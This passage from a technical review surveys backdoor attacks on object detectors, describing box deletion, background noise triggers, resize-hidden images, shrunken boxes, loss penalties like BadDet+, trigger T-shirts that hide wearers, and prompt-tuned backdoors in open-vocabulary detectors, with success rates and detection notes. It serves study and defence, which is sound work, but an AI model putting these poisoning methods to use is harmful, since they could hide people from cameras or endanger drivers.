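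The inspector can run a detector trained on other data and look at confident detections that have no box in the annotation. A detector trained on the suspect data might have learned to miss the same people. Penquitt and colleagues tested several such methods on real annotation errors, and the simplest, sorting the detections by confidence, did best. On VOC it found 54% of the errors, and 37% of the detections it flagged were real errors. Those errors include many tiny objects and misplaced boxes, whereas a large person in the foreground would presumably come near the top of the list, so a careful buyer has a good chance of catching plain deletion.

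### Putting the trigger where there is nothing

*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes an attack that pastes small squares of coloured noise into empty areas outside the boxes in training images, such as sky, road or wall. This is clean-annotation poisoning in the strict sense, because the annotations are unchanged and every visible object keeps its correct box and label.

Like deletion, the attack works because training lowers the detector's confidence wherever the annotation has no box. The noise square appears only in such places, so the detector learns to associate it with "no object". When the attacker later puts the square on a person or a car, this association outweighs the object's features, and the detector outputs no box. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal stage also learns to skip the square.

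Placing the trigger only on background teaches hiding less directly than deleting boxes does. The training images never show the trigger on an object, so the attack relies on the detector generalizing from background to objects. Each example probably also changes the detector less, because the detector already gives an empty stretch of road an object score close to zero and needs little correction.

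The attacker can make up for this by adding many squares. Cheng and colleagues put five in each poisoned image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, COCO's 118,000 training images would contain about 59,000 squares. For two of the four detectors, they poisoned every image.

| Detector | Images poisoned | ASR | Objects a clean detector loses to the same square | mAP, clean detector | mAP, backdoored detector |
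|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 39.9 | 39.1 |

The test was strict in counting only objects that the same detector had found without the trigger, so ordinary misses didn't inflate the success rate. Each object also had to be at least five times the square's width and height, so the square couldn't hide it simply by covering it. The objects could be of any class.

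The results for Faster R-CNN and DETR are less alarming because they depend on poisoning every training image, which requires the attacker to supply the whole dataset. For YOLOv3, Cheng and colleagues also tried poisoning fewer images. The attack hid 92.6% of objects when 5% of images were poisoned, but only 43.9% when 1% were. The success rate stayed above 97% when the squares were smaller or fainter, when each image had only one square, and when a copyright mark replaced the noise, but Cheng and colleagues poisoned every training image in those tests.

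The backdoor survived further training on 21,000 clean images, after which the attack success rate on YOLOv3 was still above 90%. The rate was 97.5% on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes that the detector had not trained on. These 2023 figures depend on trigger size, however. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to each object in 2026, plain background poisoning hid only 32% to 38% of objects on three detectors.

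An inspector who compares boxes with objects will find nothing wrong, but anyone who looks at the pictures will see squares of coloured noise in the sky in one image out of ten. The copyright mark would attract less attention because many photographs on the internet have one, but a person who wanted to hide would have to wear the mark. Cheng and colleagues pasted all their triggers into the image files, so whether a printed mark would work is unknown.

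### Pictures that change when they shrink

Detectors rarely train on images at their original size. The software first shrinks each photograph to, say, 416 by 416 pixels, but people normally inspect the larger version. *TransCAB* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) exploits this with images that show one scene at full size and a different one when shrunk. Largely the same researchers had built the bear-shirt backdoor described in *Dangerous Cloaking*.

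The trick works because common resizing methods ignore much of the original picture. When OpenCV, a widely used image library, reduces an image to a fifth of its width and height with linear interpolation, it computes each new pixel from at most four of the 25 it replaces. An attacker who changes only the pixels OpenCV uses can control what the small picture shows while leaving the large one almost unchanged.

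Ma, Li and colleagues start with a small photograph of someone in the blue bear shirt, perhaps beside a bicycle. They erase the person with an ordinary photo-editing tool, which fills the gap with background, and enlarge the result. This gives a big, clean copy of the same scene with the bicycle still in place. An optimisation then looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the clean copy $S$ that makes its reduced version match the original photograph $T$:

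$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed at any pixel. Making one such image takes a personal computer about 30 minutes.

The attacker annotates only the bicycle, which is correct for the large image. When the image is reduced, the person in the blue shirt reappears without a box. Training the detector on this image has the same effect as deleting the person's box.

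When Ma, Li and colleagues hid the photograph inside an unrelated picture instead of the clean copy, the boxes no longer matched anything in the small image. The backdoor still hid the person in the blue shirt, but other people and even bicycles often vanished whenever that person appeared, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

They tested the method on 16 videos of real indoor and outdoor scenes, with a real shirt. On YOLOv4, 20 poisoned images among 14,041 were enough to hide the wearer in 90% to 94% of frames on average, though the figure ranged from 52% to 100% in single videos. These 20 images were well chosen. Among ten detectors trained with random selections, one missed the wearer in 94% of frames and another in only 59%. The set behind the 59% result had more pictures taken from behind, where the bear is out of sight, and too many from the same scene.

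The same poisoned images, made for YOLOv4, worked almost as well on YOLOv3, at 86%, but hid the wearer from CenterNet in only 36% of frames. Poisoning 0.5% of the training images, about 70 pictures, raised the CenterNet figure to 98%. For Faster R-CNN, Ma, Li and colleagues report only a backdoor that changes the person's label, so they give no evidence that the method hides people from two-stage detectors. All of these detectors date from 2020 or earlier, and Dunnett and colleagues left the method out of their 2026 comparison.

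A poisoned image works for only one input size and one resizing method. The attacker doesn't control either, so has to know or guess both. Guessing is feasible because most people keep the default settings. YOLOv4 has three common input sizes, and Ma, Li and colleagues estimate that about 60 images would cover all three.

They also admit that it is easy to defeat. Resizing each picture to a random intermediate size before the final one destroys the hidden image, although the attack occasionally survives if the intermediate width and height are whole multiples of the final ones. Choosing an unusual input size also works. Their own training routinely included random scaling to add variety, and the backdoor survived, presumably because the scaling came after the pictures were reduced. If so, a pipeline that randomly scales the original photograph before reducing it might block the attack by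 accident.

Detecting the poisoned images is harder than making them harmless. Ma, Li and colleagues tried an existing detection tool on 34 poisoned and 34 clean images. One of its methods missed every poisoned image. Another caught 71% of them but also rejected 56% of the clean ones. An inspector can still spot the problem without a special tool by looking at the images *after* resizing, when the person in the blue shirt is clearly visible but has no box.

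### Boxes that are slightly too small

Shahzad and colleagues keep every box but make some smaller. They aim to mislead a driver-assistance system that estimates the distance to a car from the size of its box, as a cheap camera-only system might. If the box is too small, the car seems farther away than it is, and the collision warning comes late or not at all.

To decide how much to shrink each box, they fit a curve that relates its height $h$ to the car's distance $d$:

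$$d=\frac{k}{h}+c$$

They then choose the height $h'$ that corresponds to a distance five metres greater. Solving for it gives

$$\frac{h'}{h}=\frac{d-c}{d-c+5}$$

and they reduce the width by the same proportion. With $c$ set to zero for simplicity, the box of a car 50 metres away loses 9% of its height, which hardly anyone would notice. At 20 metres it loses 20%, and at 10 metres a third.

Shahzad and colleagues trained YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 detectors on KITTI, pasting a Pokéball 40% as high as the car's bounding box onto each poisoned car. They report that the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the medium-sized YOLOv9m when 4% of the annotated objects were poisoned. Larger versions were easier to attack. With 1% of the eligible cars poisoned, the attack success rate was 31% on the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% on the medium one.

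The attack's success rate covers only predicted boxes that match a shrunken box with an IoU of at least 0.6. A match counts as a success if the predicted height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. Cars with no matching box are left out, which inflates the success rate at close range. For a car 10 metres away, the true box and the shrunken box have an IoU of only 0.44. If the detector ignored the trigger and drew the correct box, that box would not match, and the failed attack would not be counted. By the same formula, this applies to cars closer than about 17 metres.

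The distance estimates are better evidence that the attack works. DECADE, a small network that computes distance from the box, had an average error of 1.67 metres without the attack. With the trigger present, the error rose to as much as 5.51 metres, slightly more than the five metres Shahzad and colleagues aimed for. The 5.51-metre error came from a detector trained with half of the eligible cars poisoned, but most detectors with success rates of 95% or more produced errors of around five metres.

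The object doesn't disappear, although the usual scoring rule could count it as missed. A car closer than about 12 metres would get a box whose IoU with the true one is below 0.5, which many papers treat as a miss. The detector still reports a car in roughly the right place, so a system that brakes for any car ahead could still react to it.

Shrunken boxes are hard to tell from ordinary labeling mistakes. In three of the four datasets that Penquitt and colleagues checked, large, clear objects had a badly placed box more often than no box. KITTI alone had 2,174 such boxes, compared with roughly 1,500 shrunken boxes in this attack. Shahzad and colleagues say that mAP stays the same on images with the trigger, but they score those images against the shrunken boxes. A buyer who scored them against correct boxes should see a drop, particularly at strict IoU thresholds.

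### What each method costs the attacker

| Method | What the attacker needs | What an auditor sees | Does the object disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting boxes | Control of some images and annotations | People in the same shirt without boxes | Yes |
| Background triggers | Control of images only, but at least 5% of them in the tests that worked well | Correct boxes, and a repeated pattern in empty areas | Yes, in half to nine tenths of cases with a fixed-size digital trigger |
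| Resized images | Control of a few images and annotations, and knowledge of the input size and resizing method | A normal picture at full size, a person without a box at training size | Yes, with a real shirt on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet |
| Shrunken boxes | Control of some images and annotations | A box round every car, some too tight, and the trigger on those cars | No, it seems farther away |

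Attackers can therefore teach a detector to hide objects without leaving any visible object unboxed. The resizing method comes closest to what an attacker would want because it needs few images and works with ordinary clothing, but it is also the easiest to block. The other two methods avoid missing boxes but leave a different clue, such as the same Pokéball on 1,500 cars, which an inspector who checks only the boxes could miss.

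## When do poisoned images alone fail, and what does control of training add?

An attacker who can alter only images and annotations doesn't succeed against every detector. In 2025, Ma and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2015, on the poisoned images of the blue bear shirt that had worked on three one-stage detectors. Those images made up about 3% of the training data. The one-stage detectors had missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of frames on average, but Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14% of frames, averaged over 16 videos.

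The 14% average overstates how well the attack usually worked. Two videos shot at the entrance to an underground car park gave 89% and 81%, while the other 14 averaged 4% and none exceeded 12%. The light at the entrance was poor, but a third video shot there under the same conditions gave 5%, so poor light alone probably doesn't explain the high rates. Ma and colleagues don't give a figure for a clean Faster R-CNN on the same videos, so some of the 4% may be ordinary misses.

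### Why Faster R-CNN learned so little from the missing boxes

Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the first stage of Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network, which trains on only a small sample of anchors, 256 per image at each step. For each annotated box, it uses the anchor with the highest IoU and any other with an IoU above 0.7 as object examples. It then draws background examples at random from the anchors with an IoU below 0.3.

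Suppose an image has 12,000 anchors, 10 of which cover the person in the blue shirt. Once the attacker deletes that person's box, the 10 anchors join the pool of background. If the network draws 250 background anchors, the expected number that cover the person is

$$10\times\frac{250}{12{,}000}\approx 0.2$$

In about four steps out of five it draws none of the 10, and the proposal network learns nothing about the person from that image.

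Anchors on people with boxes are used without random sampling. If each of those people also has 10 well-placed anchors, all 10 raise the score for a person at every step, while an average of 0.2 anchors lower it for the person in the blue shirt. A one-stage detector that trains on every anchor would use all 10 of that person's anchors too, nearly 50 times as many.

The explanation is plausible, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often the network sampled the person. The explanation also covers only the first stage. If the network proposes the person's region anyway, the second stage has to classify it, and an unlabelled person counts as background there too. Random sampling also slows the learning rather than preventing it, since over 100 passes through the data, the person in the example would still serve as background in about 19.

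More poisoned images should therefore help the attack, and an older result suggests they do. In 2022, Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images and hid 67% to 80% of people from Faster R-CNN, more than they hid from YOLOv3. The comparison is loose because they used a digital trigger and different test images, but their result shows that poisoned data can also backdoor two-stage detectors.

### Two changes to the training

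An attacker who runs the training doesn't have to rely on chance. Ma and colleagues changed the training of Faster R-CNN in two ways and used the same poisoned images as before.

The first change acts on the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into a map of visual features for both stages to use. They covered the person in the trigger shirt with a plain block, for example a grey one, and ran both versions of the image through the backbone. An extra term in the loss measures how much the two sets of features differ:

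$$L_f=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x\in D_p}\mathrm{SmoothL1}\left(F(x),\,F(x_{\text{mask}})\right)$$

Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images, $F(x)$ denotes the features of image $x$, and SmoothL1 is a standard measure of distance. Training reduces this distance, so the features of a person in the shirt come to resemble those of a blank patch, which leaves both stages with little information for detecting the person.

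The second change concerns the anchors. The attacker leaves the hidden person's box in the annotation. The training program selects the anchors that fit the box well, as usual, but trains them as background. In the example above, about 10 anchors instead of 0.2 would lower the person's score at every step. The annotations of the poisoned images are now correct, because the training program carries out the attack instead of the data.

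With both changes, the average ASR rose from 14% to 94%. The lowest ASR among the 16 videos was 83%, and it was 100% in two further videos of a crowded indoor scene. The backdoored detector's mAP on clean images was 79.78, compared with 79.81 for the clean detector.

Ma and colleagues report results only for the two changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. If the new treatment of anchors produced most of the effect, that would support their explanation of the original failure, but if the grey block did, the sampling of anchors may have mattered less than they thought.

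### How mAP can fall when nothing disappears

*BadDet+* (January 2026) questions more broadly whether earlier attacks worked as well as reported. Dunnett and colleagues first object to using a fall in mAP as a sign that objects have disappeared. A detector can find every object and still get a low mAP if it adds false boxes.

Suppose a test set contains 10 people and the detector draws a correct box around each of them, but also draws 20 false boxes. Ranked by confidence, each correct box comes just after two false ones. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is then 1/3 at every level of recall, so the average precision is 33, although nobody has disappeared. With nine false boxes per person, it would be 10.

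When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the zero-size attack by Luo and colleagues, the false boxes were often duplicates on objects the detectors had already found, or phantom boxes close to them. Misplaced boxes also lower mAP, because on COCO it is usually averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.62, for example, counts as correct at only three of them.

They therefore counted objects as well. For each object large enough to carry the trigger, they made a separate copy of the image with the trigger on that object alone. They counted the object as hidden if the detector returned no box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. (An object that the detector gives a wrong label also counts as hidden under this rule.) The two measures disagree sharply for the zero-size attack on COCO:

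| Detector | mAP, clean images and no backdoor | mAP, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 4.9 | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 3.8 | 44.4% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 0.2 | 97.9% |

FCOS, a detector from 2019, still found 71% of the objects, although the attack looks nearly perfect on all three detectors when judged by mAP.

### Trigger size and position

They also object to the trigger. An attacker who edits image files can paste in a square of the same pixel size every time, but a sticker on a real car looks half as wide when the car is twice as far away. A useful backdoor has to respond to the sticker at all these sizes and anywhere on the car.

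Dunnett and colleagues tested how trigger size affects the background triggers of Cheng and colleagues. Scaling the trigger to each object cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 62% to 38% on Faster R-CNN, from 56% to 33% on FCOS and from 51% to 32% on DINO. Training with square triggers of many sizes almost removed the sensitivity to size, and the ASR with scaled triggers rose to 62%, 55% and 80%, respectively. On DINO, however, this training lowered the mAP on clean images from 50.4 to 38.5.

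Tests in *DETOUR* suggest the same, although they measure a backdoor that changes labels rather than one that hides objects. The detector was DETR, a transformer from 2020, and during training the trigger was always in the top left corner of the image. When the researchers moved it across a grid of 144 positions covering the whole image, the average ASR was about 4%. Close to the corner, a 10-pixel trigger averaged 13% and a 50-pixel one 51%, so the backdoor still responded to some triggers a little away from the original position. After training with a 50-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 76% or 87% of the time at that size, depending on how the researchers inserted the trigger, and less often at larger and smaller sizes. To overcome these limits, they train with pictures of an ordinary mug, seen from several angles and pasted in at many sizes and positions.

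### Box deletion tested again

Dunnett and colleagues repeated plain box deletion. Their trigger was a blue square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, but always between 4 and 24 pixels. They put it on objects of any class, in COCO and in the Mapillary collection of traffic signs. They always centered the square on the object in COCO, but tried both fixed and random positions on signs. For the sign tests, they also added YOLOv5, a one-stage detector from 2020. For comparison, they trained each detector with BadDet+, their own attack, which also changes the loss function.

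The table gives the ASR in these digital tests. For signs, the first number is for fixed positions and the second for random ones.

| Detector | COCO, deletion | COCO, BadDet+ | Signs, deletion | Signs, BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35.1% | 97.0% | 59.0% / 27.5% | 93.8% / 83.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.7% | 98.5% | 4.2% / 3.9% | 94.9% / 89.4% |
| DINO | 97.4% | 97.6% | 94.4% / 87.2% | 97.8% / 92.3% |
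| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 65.1% / 17.3% | 93.0% / 87.1% |

Deletion did poorly on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and on YOLOv5 its results depended heavily on the position of the square. The 4% result for Faster R-CNN on signs happens to match what Ma and colleagues saw in most of their videos.

DINO is the exception. Deleting boxes hid 97.4% of COCO objects from it, almost the same share as BadDet+, but clean mAP fell from 50.4 to 38.0, which a buyer who tested the detector would notice. The attack was much harder to spot on signs. It hid 94.4% of them when the square was in a fixed position, while mAP fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. A data-only attacker who chose DINO would have had little need to control the training.

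The comparison isn't entirely even, because BadDet+ poisoned half of the training images while the older attacks used the rates from their original papers. But Dunnett and colleagues also varied the older attacks' rates. Poisoning more images made deletion more effective and clean accuracy worse, and no rate brought deletion close to BadDet+ on FCOS. BadDet+ improved steadily as its poisoning rate rose from 1% to 30%, so it needs far more poisoned images than Ma and colleagues used. That may not matter to an attacker who runs the training, since nobody else has to see the images.

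The blue square didn't favour their attack either. Green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares all worked at least as well on FCOS and DINO.

### How the penalty works

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector is confident about an object that carries the trigger. As in the second change by Ma and colleagues, the training program needs to know where the hidden objects are, so it keeps their true boxes and a mark showing which objects have the trigger. For each such object $i$, Dunnett and colleagues take every predicted box $j$ that overlaps it by more than a set IoU and add up

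$$P=\sum_{i,j}-\log\left[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\right]$$

$z_{j,y_i}$ is box $j$'s logit for the object's true class $y_i$. The penalty becomes large when this logit rises above the threshold $\tau$. The standard sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, converts a logit to a confidence.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Write $t$ for the logit minus the threshold. Since $1-\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{t})$,

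$$-\log\left[1-\sigma(t)\right]=\log\left(1+e^{t}\right)$$

For a box whose logit is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is $\log(1+e^{3})=3.05$. For a box 3 below the threshold, it is $\log(1+e^{-3})=0.05$. The gradient is $\sigma(t)$, where $t$ is the logit minus the threshold, so it is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The penalty therefore strongly lowers confident predictions and has little effect once they are suppressed.

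With $\tau$ at zero, this is the same cross-entropy loss that a deleted box produces. The person in the earlier example, with a confidence of 0.9 and no box, had a loss of 2.303, and the penalty for that person would also be 2.303. BadDet+ differs in where it applies the pressure and how much weight it gives it. Deletion leaves ordinary training to find the hidden person among thousands of background regions. The penalty goes straight to the predictions on top of the object, and it covers all of them, so a neighbouring candidate box can't simply take over when the best one drops out. It then enters the total loss as a separate term,

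$$L=L_{\text{det}}+\lambda P$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's normal loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack. Dunnett and colleagues used a weight of 1 for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO but only 0.001 for YOLOv5, whose clean accuracy suffered at weights above 0.01.

Faster R-CNN needs a small adjustment because its class scores compete with one another, so a high logit for "person" means little if the logit for "background" is higher still. There the penalty uses the true class's lead over all the others combined instead of its logit. If the true class has a logit of $a$ and the others have logits $b_1,\dots,b_n$, the lead is

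$$a-\log\left(e^{b_1}+\dots+e^{b_n}\right)$$

If "person" has a logit of 4, "background" has a logit of 1 and the rest are negligible, the lead is 3.

Dunnett and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the penalty should not affect normal detection. They assume that a triggered object's features are the clean object's features plus a separate contribution from the trigger, and that the two are uncorrelated. If so, the penalty changes only the detector's response to the trigger, as the negative weight did in the toy model. This prediction held less well on DINO, where mAP on clean COCO images fell by six points, than on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, where it fell by about one.

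### What makes some detectors harder to poison

Deletion failed on FCOS, which has no region proposal network, so the sampling of anchors can't explain that failure. Dunnett and colleagues suggest two other causes. First, detectors make so many background predictions that the few covering hidden objects contribute little to the total loss. Second, FCOS and Faster R-CNN match each object to several overlapping predictions during training, while DINO matches it to only one. An attack on FCOS has to suppress all of the overlapping predictions, because the detector still finds the object if any one of them scores above the threshold.

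The argument about matching was developed mainly for attacks that change labels, and it fits the disappearance results only partly. As it predicts, DINO is easy to poison and FCOS and Faster R-CNN are hard. But it puts YOLOv5 in the same group as DINO, and when the trigger was in random positions, deletion hid 17% of signs from YOLOv5 and 87% from DINO.

The classification loss doesn't explain the pattern either. DINO and FCOS both use focal loss, yet deletion hid 97% of COCO objects from DINO and 35% from FCOS. Anchor sampling may still explain part of Faster R-CNN's extra resistance. On signs with the trigger in a fixed position, deletion worked 59% of the time on FCOS and 4% on Faster R-CNN. Separating the effects of matching and sampling would require changing only one of them in a single detector, which neither Ma and colleagues nor Dunnett and colleagues did.

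### Small squares and real shirts

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks are "consistently unreliable" without influence over the training. In another study, however, a T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet in nearly every frame. The only detector both studies tested was Faster R-CNN, and both found that deletion mostly failed on it. Their other experiments differ in several ways at once.

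The most obvious difference is the size of the trigger. If a person's box is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, Dunnett and colleagues' square measures 10 by 10 pixels and covers 0.3% of the box. A T-shirt might cover a third of it, about a hundred times as much. A detector can learn to recognise a shirt far more easily than the square, and can still recognise it when the square would be a few blurred pixels.

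Ma and colleagues also prepared their poisoned images with more care. They filmed people wearing the shirt, so the trigger appeared with folds and shadows and from different angles, and they included cover samples. Adding 50 pictures taken under difficult conditions, such as poor light and long distances, raised the average ASR on YOLOv3 from 86% to 98%.

Also, their backdoor had to hide only people, whereas the one Dunnett and colleagues tested had to hide objects from all 80 COCO classes. The T-shirt videos show a few people, most of them within 10 metres of the camera. The digital tests cover a far wider range of objects and scenes, so they are better evidence of how deletion performs in general, while the videos show how well one carefully prepared attack can do.

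The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *CIS-BA* (December 2025), because the attacker in that study controls only the annotations. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. COCO already contains many such pictures, so the attacker doesn't have to add or alter any images. The researchers searched the annotations for people whose head was level with an umbrella and whose body was within its width. They found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images (1.5% of the training set) and deleted the boxes around these people but kept those around the umbrellas. They then trained YOLOv3 (2018) and YOLOv8 (2023) from the official pretrained weights, with default settings except for batch size.

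In six videos with a steady umbrella, YOLOv3 missed the person in 99.7% of frames on average and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. The videos covered distances up to 17 metres, strong sunlight and a full turn of the body. In three more videos the person moved the umbrella, and the detectors missed the person in an average of 95.4% and 95.9% of the frames where it was in the right position. When it was out of position, they missed the person in only 0.5% and 1.6% of frames. These frames serve as a control, showing that both detectors normally find the same people with the same umbrellas. The backdoored detectors' mAP at an IoU of 0.5 stayed within 0.3 points of the clean detectors' scores.

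The three videos with a moving umbrella involved only two people and two umbrellas, and the ASR on YOLOv8 fell to 92% with the second umbrella. Many of the failures and false alarms occurred when the umbrella was near the boundary between trigger and non-trigger positions. Testing more people and places might lower the averages, but would be unlikely to bring them down to the 17% or 35% that Dunnett and colleagues measured with their squares.

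The umbrella result also supports the idea that large triggers are easier to learn. YOLOv3 makes predictions on both coarse and fine grids. The researchers found that its 40 by 40 grid gave the hidden person a very low score, while the finer 80 by 80 grid didn't respond to the trigger. They suggest that each cell of the finer grid draws on too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella.

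Poisoned images alone are unreliable when the trigger is small and has to hide any kind of object, and at a poisoning rate of 3% they mostly fail on Faster R-CNN. But they can work very well on YOLO detectors and CenterNet when the trigger is large and the target is a single class, so "consistently unreliable" is too strong. YOLOv8 is the newest YOLO version in these tests. Shahzad and colleagues attacked YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 with poisoned data in 2025, but their method shrinks boxes and leaves the object detected. None of these papers tests whether deletion works as well on YOLO26.

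### Detectors that take instructions in words

Open-vocabulary detectors, a newer kind, have no fixed list of classes. The user types the names of the objects to look for, such as "cat. dog. horse.", and the detector compares each region of the image with those words. Their makers train them on huge collections of images and text that an attacker would struggle to poison. The attacker has a more realistic opportunity later, when a company hires someone to adapt the finished model to its own pictures.

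*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) studies a contractor of this kind, who leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, which the model processes along with the image and the words. The prompts contain about 0.2 million adjustable numbers, compared with 21 to 36 million for the forms of fine-tuning in the same study. Each training step reduces the sum of the normal loss on clean images and a second loss on images with the trigger, whose labels omit the target object's box.

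The trigger is a digital patch that training optimises together with the prompts. It starts at a fifth of the object's height and width, which makes it easier to learn, and shrinks to a tenth for the last five of 15 passes. The attacker has full control of training, so these experiments can't show whether poisoned data alone would be enough.

Raj and Arora tested the attack on Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary version of DINO, with six small image sets. They compared adding prompts only to the text, only to the image, and to both. Each cell shows the average precision for the class they wanted to hide, first on clean images and then on triggered ones.

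| Images and hidden class | Word prompts | Image prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, bus | 78.6 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 3.9 | 83.5 → 6.8 |
| Aquarium, jellyfish | 30.3 → 29.4 | 54.6 → 12.4 | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Drone photographs, car | 17.5 → 17.5 | 31.5 → 18.2 | 39.8 → 35.2 |
| Shellfish, lobster | 47.5 → 47.5 | 58.0 → 3.5 | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| Thermal images, person | 55.3 → 55.8 | 63.2 → 59.1 | 63.9 → 24.6 |
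| Mushrooms, one of two species | 61.7 → 78.9 | 78.7 → 8.5 | 80.4 → 26.3 |

The reported ASR was 100% in 17 of these 18 cases and 90% in the other. It was 100% even for buses with word prompts, where the trigger made no difference to average precision. Raj and Arora explain that a detector can suppress a class whether or not the trigger is present. Their ASR counts an object as hidden if no well-placed box scores above 0.5. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when all of them are below 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues showed that mAP can exaggerate an attack's success by collapsing while most objects remain visible. In the bus case, ASR exaggerated it by reaching 100% without a working backdoor.

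For this reason, Raj and Arora call an attack successful only if the trigger at least halves the average precision and the tuned model has higher average precision on clean images than the original model. By that standard, image and word prompts together succeeded on five of the six test sets. Image prompts alone succeeded on four, failing on the drone photographs and the thermal images of people, and word prompts alone succeeded on none. Some of the test sets are tiny, with 15 drone photographs and five pictures of mushrooms, so chance may have strongly affected those results in particular.

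The attack also worked on GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector. With prompts on both sides, the trigger reduced average precision to zero on four of the six sets and to 3 on the thermal images. On the drone photographs, tuning damaged the detector itself, reducing average precision for cars from 24.8 to 4.5 even without the trigger.

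## How well does a trigger T-shirt hide a person in real footage?

A trigger T-shirt can hide its wearer from a poisoned detector in almost every frame when a phone films at close range. Ma and colleagues filmed the blue bear shirt in a range of indoor and outdoor settings, and the three one-stage detectors they had poisoned missed the wearer in 98% to 99% of frames on average. A face printed on a T-shirt worked less well in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023), hiding the wearer in 36% to 78% of frames. Neither study tested a trigger shirt on a surveillance camera, which usually hangs higher, films from farther away and compresses its pictures more.

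### The shirt and the clips

The bear-shirt experiments date from 2022, and Ma and colleagues published the extended version in August 2025. The researchers added 50 images taken in difficult conditions to the 502 training images of the $3.50 shirt. They report a poisoned share of about 3%, but the training data also has 14,041 clean images, which makes the share 3.5% with 502 poisoned images and 3.8% with all 552. The main results come from detectors trained with all 552.

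For testing, Ma and colleagues shot 19 unedited, single-take clips with an iPhone 11 at 1080p and 60 frames per second. Seventeen of the clips last between 6 and 22 seconds and contain about 11,400 frames in total. The other two, from a crowded underground cafeteria, add about 480. The people wearing the trigger shirt don't appear in the training images, but Ma and colleagues don't say whether the locations were also new.

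The table gives the average ASR for each setting. It leaves out one clip, in which the wearer walks away from the camera and the bear is never in view.

| Setting | Clips | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 1 to 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving round the wearer | 1 | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
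| Open outdoor area | 5 | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car-park entrance | 3 | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded basketball court | 3 | up to 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Crowded cafeteria | 2 | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lowest figure for any single clip is 83%, for YOLOv3 when the wearer turns in a full circle indoors.

Other people nearby made no visible difference. More than ten people are on the basketball court, and the detectors found the others and two bicycles but missed the wearer, who is in blue. In the cafeteria, only the wearer knew about the experiment, but they were less than four metres from the camera and faced it almost directly. In a denser crowd, people would sometimes walk in front of the wearer and cover the bear on the shirt, and the study doesn't measure how often the detectors would then find the wearer again.

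A hat also worked as a trigger in a preliminary test, but Ma and colleagues give no success rate for it. They chose clothing for the main study because a security guard may ask someone to take off a hat but rarely a T-shirt.

### What the camera has to capture

The clip filmed from behind is the clearest evidence that the bear has to be visible. Three people walk down the ramp of the car park with their backs to the camera, and the backdoored detector misses the person in the blue shirt in only 5 of 661 frames, or 0.75%. When people walk up the same ramp facing the camera, the detectors miss the wearer in every frame. Neither the location nor the blue cloth is therefore enough to make the wearer disappear.

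The results from the clips in which the wearer turns are harder to interpret. In one, the camera moves through 210 degrees, from behind the wearer to the front, so the bear should be out of view for much of the clip. Ma and colleagues write that the detector finds the wearer when the bear is hidden, yet they report an ASR of 100% for two detectors and 99.8% for the third. They don't explain whether they left out the frames without a visible bear or the detectors also missed the wearer from behind. If the detectors did miss the wearer from behind, the backdoor would respond to more than the combination of blue and a bear, at least at one metre.

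Distance, which Ma and colleagues rank with light as the most important factor, matters partly because the detector works on a reduced copy of each frame, which for the two YOLO detectors in this study is 416 pixels wide. Suppose the camera takes in an angle of 60 degrees and the bear is 20 centimetres wide. At a distance of $d$ metres, the bear's width in pixels is

$$\frac{416\times 0.2}{2d\tan 30^\circ}\approx\frac{72}{d}$$

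The bear is 36 pixels wide at two metres and 7 pixels wide at ten. At twenty metres it would be fewer than 4 pixels wide, which is hardly enough to recognise it. It would shrink to that size at a shorter distance if the camera had a wider view, and at a longer distance if the detector took in larger images.

On the basketball court, about seven pixels seem to have been enough to hide a person, but only because the researchers had added the 50 images taken in difficult conditions. Without those images, the attack on YOLOv3 worked much less well there. The next table compares the detector with and without them, and the lowest result for a single clip is in brackets.

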